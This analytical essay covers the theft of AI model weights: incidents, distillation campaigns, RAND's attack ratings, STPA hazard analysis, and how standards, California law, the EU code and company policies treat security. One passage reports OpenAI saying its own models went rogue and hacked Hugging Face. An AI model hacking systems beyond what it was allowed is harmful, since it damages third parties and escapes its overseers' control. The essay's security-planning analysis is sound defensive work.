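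Ding's case shows how small thefts add up. According to the US Justice Department, he took the pages over about eleven months and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Much of the material described Google's AI chips. In January 2026, he became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage in the United States. Toner describes what the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023 as algorithmic secrets, and notes that such a secret may be only a sentence or two long. An egress cap would not have stopped anyone from taking something that short.

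Of these events, the one involving Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the loss of a dangerous model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The group reportedly could use the model but did not get its files, which is a smaller loss because Anthropic could cut off the access. The case supports offering partners an interface instead of the weights, but it shows that a partner's security still determines who can use the model.

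The same essay describes Anthropic's accidental disclosures a few weeks earlier. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes the release of the Claude Code source to a packaging error. That code uses the model but does not contain its weights.

Mistral's loss in May 2026 is harder to judge. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists 450 code repositories and some training data. The thieves asked for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, and advertised code for training and delivering models. Mistral confirmed the intrusion but said the thieves had not reached its core code or research systems. Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) reported that similar code was on sale again in September and that Mistral denied a second break-in. Both accounts of the code's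 importance may be unreliable, since thieves have reason to exaggerate what they are selling and the company has reason to play it down. The low price suggests that the thieves did not think they had the means to build a leading model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the July intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

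Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports an allegation that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room where executives met. If prosecutors are right, he was after information that might never have been stored in a file.

### Capability copied through ordinary queries

The largest campaigns on public record against AI developers used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The developer can collect these answers by asking questions as a customer, without breaking into the systems that store the weights.

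In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities on a large scale. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic described a larger case in a letter to two senators dated June 10. It said that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

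These figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy legitimate customer might have. One such account would be very hard to detect, so a company would have to notice what thousands of them had in common.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning naming Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies from February. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

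Many people in the field regard distillation as ordinary practice. Toner says that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil commercial models for research. The September warning also describes the technique as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. American companies object to the fake accounts and to the use of distillation to build competing models, which their terms of service forbid.

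NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, found evidence in Chinese papers, patents and company documents of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In one openly published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. When American officials complained in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

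Querying a model is also legally different from copying it. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an interface is not exporting it.

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but only weak evidence of how much they gain from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Toner had judged in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up, and she warned against underrating their own researchers. The committees had seven months of investigation and classified briefings, so they may know more than Toner could. But counts of queries can't settle the question, because they don't measure how much the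 distilled model improved. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results.

### Whether a plan confined to stores misses distillation

A plan that covers only the places where weights are stored misses these campaigns. According to Anthropic, the Alibaba operators needed only what it sells to the public, so securing every store to SL5 would have made no difference.

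An egress cap would not have helped either. Suppose that each of Claude's answers was one page of text, or about 3,000 bytes:

- data taken: 28.8 million × 3,000 bytes = 86.4 GB
- average over 45 days: 1.9 GB a day
- time needed under a 0.91 Mbit/s cap: 86.4 ÷ 9.9 = about 9 days

A cap on outgoing data strict enough to make stealing the illustrative model's full-size weights take a year would let all of the campaign's data out in nine days. On a text service that sends its users 3 TB a day, the campaign would account for less than a thousandth of the traffic.

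Even so, distillation is a poor choice for the worst-case scenario. Toner says nobody can steal a whole model this way, because the answers only replace or shorten some stages of training. The copier still needs chips, engineers and a model to train. Reuters also found that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. A thief with the weights has all of those capabilities and can remove the refusals, whereas someone distilling a public model has only the answers it gives. The public could not query the research variant in the four-store example at all.

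Distillation may still cost a developer more than theft on average, because it is known to happen. To use invented figures, if the yearly chance of losing the $600 million production model is 1%, the expected loss is $6 million a year. If distillation campaigns are almost certain each year and do $50 million of harm, the expected loss is about $50 million. A developer could plan for distillation as a separate alternative scenario, like the one in EPA's air rule, with its own loss estimate and defences. Those defences could include checking who opens accounts and sharing information about suspicious accounts with other companies.

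The two scenarios also affect each other. If distillation improves the models a thief could use without stealing anything, a theft of weights adds less harm, though total harm may be higher. But someone who has already collected millions of answers could make better use of stolen training code. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

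The Alibaba case is also a rare check on the text-only example of exfiltration time, which assumes that the thief controls 200,000 user accounts a day. The largest campaign that Anthropic had detected used about 25,000 in total. With that many accounts, moving the compressed copy out would take 1,500 days instead of 187.5, and the chance of success would fall from 83% to 22%. An undetected campaign could have been larger, so 25,000 is better treated as a number that a thief can certainly reach than as a maximum.

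### Why so few known thefts prove so little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so thefts usually come to light because of something that happens afterwards. The leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model became known because somebody published the models. The theft of Mistral's code became known when TeamPCP tried to sell it, and Ding's thefts became known when prosecutors charged him. An intelligence service that stole weights for its own use would not publish or sell them, and it would be beyond the reach of most prosecutors. The public record is therefore biased towards enthusiasts, criminals and insiders who got caught.

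If criminals had often stolen the weights of leading models, some would probably have tried to sell them or dumped them online, and buyers would have talked. The record contains no such case, which is moderate evidence that few criminals have succeeded. It is very weak evidence about theft by states, which matter most for the worst case.

Companies also have reasons to keep thefts quiet, since an admission may alarm customers and investors or invite further attacks. The New York Times revealed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only in July 2024. It reported that executives had told employees but not the public, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. By the same reasoning, a company might not disclose the theft of model weights, because they are not customer data.

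Even legislators have had trouble getting information about model security. In April 2026, Senators Banks and Grassley wrote to nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they asked whether each company could stop Chinese actors from stealing its models and whether it had a policy of telling the government about security threats. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, and wanted answers by May 20. The House committees' November report has a classified annex, so officials may know of incidents that the public does not, or they may know that nothing worse has happened, but an outside planner cannot tell which.

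Thefts can become public long after they begin, so the most recent years look safer than they were. Ding began taking files in May 2022, and prosecutors charged him 22 months later. With the same delay, a theft of weights in July 2026 would not become public until May 2028.

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that five leading developers have each gone three years without a publicly known theft of weights, making 15 developer-years. If r is the yearly chance of a theft at each developer and q is the share of thefts that become public, the chance of seeing no case is:

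(1 − r × q)^15

| Yearly chance of theft (r) | Share that become public (q) | Chance of no known case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 74% |
| 20% | All | 4% |
| 20% | One in ten | 74% |

If every theft became public, three years without a reported theft would be evidence against a yearly risk as high as 20%. If only one in ten became public, three such years would be as likely at a 20% risk as they would be at a 2% risk with every theft reported. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public. For thefts by states it is probably low, judging by what RAND's interviewees said about state attacks in general. A developer that wants to argue for a low risk therefore needs evidence from its own systems, such as complete access logs and the results of simulated break-ins.

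## Expert estimates, hazard analyses and security ratings

Thefts by states may never become public, so planners must rely heavily on expert judgement about what such a thief could do. In its 2024 study, RAND began with classes of attacker and asked experts which attacks each class could carry out. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, begins with a loss and works back to the conditions that would allow it. The starting point can change which scenario a planner chooses.

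### How RAND rated the attacks

RAND listed 38 types of attack that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access controls themselves
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes into data or networks
- physical access
- supply chains
- human intelligence, such as recruiting or pressuring staff

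An attack went on the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. Only two were experts on insider threats. RAND collected initial estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with each other. RAND rejected claims that an attack was infeasible if it was known to have happened.

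RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or commented without giving a score. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, so a particular score may depend on only a few people.

Each RAND score estimates the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences, considering both the attacker's willingness to attempt it and ability to carry it out. An operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker still needs other attacks to get them out. Each score is for the most capable member of the attacker class as of 2024.

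When it announced the study, RAND (2024) said that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures probably correspond to the two ends of the five-point scale.

### What such wide ranges can support

The contrast is good evidence that defences adequate against amateurs may fail against a state. It doesn't show that a state has an 80% chance of stealing a leading developer's weights, because that developer should have better defences than SL1 and a theft usually takes several steps. If it took four independent steps, each with an 81% to 99% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be between 43% and 96%. A thief who fails at one step may be able to try a different attack, which would raise the overall chance of success.

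"Less than 20%" is just as imprecise, since it covers both 5% and 0.1%. With 50 amateurs each making one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92% if each has a 5% chance, but only 5% if each has a 0.1% chance.

The imprecision affects the security levels because RAND used the scores to assign defences to them. It put measures against a particular attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. If a score of 1 covers everything below 20%, a developer could meet SL3 and still have no specific defence against an attack that would work for a crime syndicate nearly one time in five. SL3's general protections would presumably lower that chance, but the scores don't show by how much.

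The estimates are also weakest for the attackers who matter most to a worst-case plan. RAND's experts broadly agreed about the three least capable classes of attacker and about familiar digital attacks. They differed much more about the two most capable classes, and about attacks that use physical access, supply chains or human intelligence. Most agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large.

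RAND gives several reasons why its estimates might be too low. Most state attacks are secret, and capable states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. The study also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer would have a harder time protecting its weights from its own government if that government's intelligence services were willing to use state power at home.

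The scores are most useful to planners for choosing defences against a given class of attacker. For example, eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A developer preparing for states needs defences against those eight that a developer preparing only for criminals could omit. The scores don't include an estimate of harm, so planners can't use them to identify the worst loss.

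### Working back from a loss

STPA comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designer intended. The standard analysis has four steps:

1. Name the unacceptable losses and the hazards, which are the states of the system that could lead to them. Turn each hazard into a rule about what must never happen.
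2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and machines give commands, what they control, and what information they get back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or let it continue for too long or stop too soon.
4. Work out why that might happen. The person giving the command might have wrong information, or an intruder might have altered it.

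Leveson and William Young adapted the method for security, where someone may cause a loss deliberately. In a March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) described using it to design an AI data centre that could withstand attack by a state. They set out the steps required for the work inside the data centre and a generic design to carry them out. They removed every step and feature they judged unnecessary, then defined how each controller should behave and within what limits. They repeated this process as the design became more detailed.

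The analysis led to five design decisions. The last column of the table adds the probable effect of each on a thief.

| Subject | Decision | Probable effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays allowed | No permanent connection to users to exploit |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No network route for copying the weights out |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Fewer spare features to attack |
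| Movement of materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in altered equipment |
| People | As few as possible on site | Fewer insiders with physical access |

A data centre like this couldn't run a public chatbot, whose users expect answers within seconds. It might suit a training run, or research that can wait for results. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. This is a serious problem for developers that rent most of their computing power from commercial clouds.

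This is evidence that the method can produce a clear design, but nobody has tested that design against an attack. Comer and Young also say that agreeing on strategy first makes execution faster, "2 days vs 2 months", but this is a practitioner's impression rather than a controlled comparison. They caution that only experts in the subject can make the general design accurate, and that departing far from the standard process requires a facilitator.

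### How the same break-in can lead to two scenarios

Suppose the developer in the four-store example is preparing for theft by a crime syndicate. The developer's experts judge that the syndicate could break into the partner's server but not the developer's own systems. A planner who starts from threats would therefore prepare for the theft of the partner's 12 customer-service models, with a planning loss of $20 million.

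A planner using STPA would start from the $900 million loss, in which a thief obtains the research variant with extra training in hacking, and work back:

- **Hazard:** a readable copy of the variant is on a server with weak defences.
- **Control:** a manager approves every transfer, after checking the model's danger rating in an inventory.
- **Unsafe command:** the manager approves sending the variant to the partner.
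- **Reason:** the inventory still shows the rating of the original model, because nobody tested the variant again after its extra training.

The syndicate then breaks into the partner's server and finds the variant. The thief and the break-in are the same as in the first planner's scenario, but the loss is 45 times as large. Better security on the partner's server would help in both cases, but the developer could prevent the larger loss more cheaply by blocking the transfer of any model it had not tested since the model was last trained.

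A careful planner who started from threats might still find this scenario, since RAND's list covers less secure copies of sensitive data. However, a planner working from a list of attacks has little reason to examine how the inventory gets its ratings.

STPA, by contrast, can generate many scenarios that no plausible thief could carry out, and analysts who don't know what nation-states can do might wrongly treat a dangerous condition as safe. It therefore makes sense to use STPA to find how the largest losses could happen, and then use RAND's attacker classes to decide which of those scenarios are plausible.

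### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what they would need against a state such as China. She said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow research.

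Neither company's published reply disputed the rating. Protothema reports that Anthropic called for more investment against advanced state threats and said protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Ynet notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

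Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than an anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises what the company said in August about its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed the protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

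Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and the models are improving faster than the defences around them. Its other safeguards could also make theft more attractive to a determined rival, because stricter checks on customers and better protection against distillation make it harder to obtain a model's abilities through ordinary queries. A developer that succeeds in blocking distillation should reconsider how likely theft is.

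The August report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. This may deny useful information to attackers, but it also prevents outside planners from telling which controls are weak. Similarly, a single rating for a whole company doesn't show whether one forgotten server is much less secure than the rest.

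Less is public about OpenAI's controls. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report says that the company kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet, allowed no outside connection without specific approval, and restricted which staff could learn about new algorithms.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.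 Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

It went further in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's latest measures as first steps towards the legislation he wants for the most powerful AI. As Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports, the company:

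- delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January
- set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models
- found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems
- began replacing outside software with its own
- started moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier

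Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

The restricted clusters are probably the most important of these measures for a worst-case plan, because they can reduce what an intruder could reach in one breach. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. How much this helps depends on whether the new environments have different administrators and credentials from the old ones.

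The 18,000 fixes are harder to interpret because the figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many remain, or whether any gave access to weights. It does show that a company already near SL3 had many flaws. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were discovering across the industry, so other developers may have similar backlogs. Attackers can use the same kind of tools, so it matters how quickly developers fix the flaws.

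Outsiders can't check the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The post also notes that the company disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had put off a training run for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The blogger accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

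Six weeks is a substantial delay for the industry. Amodei said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay therefore roughly indicates how much of its lead Anthropic would give up for better protection, although the company is also using the time to work on alignment, which means making its models behave as people intend.

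### Whether to assume that a leading state will succeed

Planners have good reason to assume that a leading state could steal any model it wanted badly enough. RAND's experts rated the strongest states highly, and both intelligence agencies and large technology companies have suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security. States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, so one more attack costs much less than developing one from nothing. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that data centres and supply chains that could withstand a state take years to build, while models improve within months. On that schedule, developers will have models worth stealing before they have the defences to protect them.

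But a developer that treats theft as certain whatever it does has no reason to spend money on preventing it. The production model has a planning loss of $600 million. If $100 million of new defences would cut a state's chance of stealing it this year from 90% to 50%, the expected loss would fall by $240 million, from $540 million to $300 million. A planner who had fixed the chance at 100% would see no saving and might reject the defences.

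Even if a theft is certain to happen eventually, better defences can delay it, which reduces harms that build up over time. They can also limit how much a thief takes and improve the developer's chances of noticing the theft in time to warn likely victims.

Defences also affect which targets a state chooses. If a developer could stop most OC4 attacks, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority (OC5) operations to steal the model's weights. Even a rich state would then have to give up another target, though it would go ahead if it thought the model was important enough.

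Estimating how likely a state is to succeed depends partly on classified information that developers don't have. Rosen argues that the US government should give them access to threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do far more themselves and "should frankly be required" to do so. Both could be right, because a company can reduce the number of privileged accounts without classified information, but it may need the government's help to judge whether its isolated systems would stop a foreign agency.

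A developer should write its emergency plan on the assumption that a leading state will obtain the complete model, because neither company's defences are known to be able to prevent it. But it should set its security budget on the assumption that it can change the chance and timing of theft. If the loss would be unacceptable even with the best available defences, the developer has to consider not creating the model yet, or deleting a dangerous research variant as soon as the tests are over.

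## What standards, laws and company policies treat as the worst case

Companies mostly decide which weights need the strictest protection by looking at what a model can do. The SL5 draft standard also specifies the attacker, and California's law starts from the harm. No major standard, law or company policy bases this decision on the size of a store of weights, and none requires a developer to write down the worst theft it could suffer, as EPA requires facilities to do for chemical releases.

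### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues assume the strongest class of attacker on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend. Their strictest rules apply to "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold set by each organisation. Their draft contains no suggested test or number for this threshold. Its main example is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. The draft also covers the protection of research secrets and software, so it allows for a thief who wants both the weights and the code.

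Each Weight Enclave holds the weights behind a hardware limit on outgoing data and must be in a single facility. The isolated network around the enclaves can span several sites if the links between them pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code there. AI agents run their experiments in the surrounding network instead.

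Confining an enclave to one facility limits what a thief can reach by breaking into a building or its local network. It helps less against an attacker who has tampered with the chips in several enclaves. The draft also calls for chips that protect the weights even when an intruder controls the rest of the server or physically attacks the hardware. Current chips do not meet this standard, and developers have to persuade manufacturers years in advance to add such features.

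The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by what they can access. People at SenL-1 have ordinary corporate access, and the organisation screens them every 18 months. At SenL-3 they must also report foreign contacts. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, whom the organisation interviews, monitors intensively and screens every 13 months. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against a state or the government has to help.

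Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves each secure facility, whereas a government official does this under the US intelligence rules that the draft adapts. A developer could therefore declare that it meets the draft's building requirements without any outsider checking.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably automate AI research before then unless they change course.

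### NIST's draft and RAND's inference data center

In July 2026, NIST published a broader and much less demanding draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and lists the additional threats AI data centers face, including model theft, distillation and insiders, among whom it counts AI agents. Guo and Tomlinson consider it very important to sort data and weights by the protection they need, but don't sort them. The draft has no attacker classes or capability thresholds, so it gives the same advice for a customer-service model as for one trained to hack. It mentions limits on outgoing data only as an option for some high-security sites.

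The draft is a first step towards guidelines, and NIST is covering buildings, staff and suppliers separately. Existing standards do not fill the gap in the meantime. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. They do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data, and they have no common vocabulary for weight theft. A company might therefore pass an ordinary security audit without anyone asking where its checkpoints are.

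RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) assumes the most capable state attackers, as the SL5 draft does, but covers only finished models that are answering requests. Engineers would divide the data center into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. They would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND believes developers could build such a center now with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security and emergency response rather than general use.

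A secure inference center protects only the copies inside it. If the developer in the four-store example moved its production servers into one, the research server would still have a planning loss of $900 million, so the worst case would not change.

### What California's law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, includes a developer's "storage" of a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

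- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

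A serious theft could fall outside these definitions. Suppose an intelligence service copies the production model and its hackers use the copy to do $600 million of damage over a year. The damage is below $1 billion, it comes from many incidents, and people direct the attacks. The developer might not have to report the theft either. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and an intelligence service that quietly kept its copy would cause neither at first.

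The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which also includes thefts that result in damage to property or its loss (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). It is unclear whether a developer has lost property when a thief copies its weights, since the developer still has the originals. Anthropic (2026) avoided this problem in a June proposal for AI legislation by counting any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. That definition is better for emergency planning, because a warning is most useful before anyone has been hurt.

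*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the principle behind SB 53, which is that companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. So far, there is little verification. Nothing requires developers to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One new law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, and another, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. On November 18, California recommended further legislation on security standards and emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

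New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that a federal law should go further and let agencies set binding standards.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to name the attackers, including insiders, that their defences should stop. It also asks them to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. A planner could use this register to trace what an intruder could reach.

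The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than another model anyone can already download. This could exempt a model that is weaker in general but better at one dangerous task. Developers must report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

The code also asks developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, such as hacking or loss of control over a model. Developers decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published an example framework based mainly on this chapter, with sections for a developer to fill in.

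### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

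*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers commit to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from SL2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking to SL4 for those that could fully automate AI research.

Both companies therefore recommend SL4 for the kind of model that Thiergart and colleagues would protect at SL5. SL5 is the safer assumption, because a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, which SL4 is not meant to stop. Anthropic does allow for a level above SL4 if the strongest plausible attackers require it.

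Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the internal ones that add significantly to certain risks, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. An outside reviewer must examine the report if a model could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. In other cases, the chief executive and another company officer usually make the final decision. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Regular outside review would partly answer that objection, but Anthropic describes its review process as an experiment.

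OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to such harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new routes. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but the framework didn't specify the response to a Critical rating.

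That omission became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI had to work out its response while developing the model. It began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and planned to recommend security controls to outside testers. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

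The table compares the documents. For the company policies, "who checks" means who judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

| Document | Trigger for the strictest protection | Worst harm | Internal copies | Weight theft | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | Capability, at a threshold the developer sets | No figure | Yes, the main concern | Enclaves, staff controls and a limit on outgoing data | The developer's security staff |
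| NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | None | No figure | Yes, in data centers | A listed threat, with general advice | Nobody; the advice is voluntary |
| Inference data center (RAND) | The most capable state attackers | No figure | Only finished models in the center | Separate parts and one-way links | Engineers, using proofs for key parts |
| SB 53 (AGORA) | Harm; computing power and revenue decide who is covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Published security practices; a report if someone is hurt | The state receives reports, but no audit is compulsory |
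| EU code | Capability and the attackers the developer names | Systemic risk, with no figure | Yes | A register of copies; a report within five days | The EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic | Capability | Existential threats or global destabilisation | The riskiest | ASL-3, with SL4 as an industry recommendation | Company leaders, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | Capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, at the Critical level | Security controls from the High level | Management, advised by an internal group |
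| Google DeepMind | Capability | Severe harm, with no figure | Some large internal deployments | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Internal bodies |

(The information on OpenAI's internal group comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.)

### The case for a compulsory theft scenario

The EU code comes closest to requiring a written theft scenario, but a developer could satisfy it with scenarios in which customers misuse the model. Anthropic's risk reports must analyse specific threats and the risk that remains after safeguards. They don't have to identify the combination of assets whose theft would do the most harm. SB 53's mention of storage gives a developer good reason to consider theft, but a general description of the developer's security could be enough to comply.

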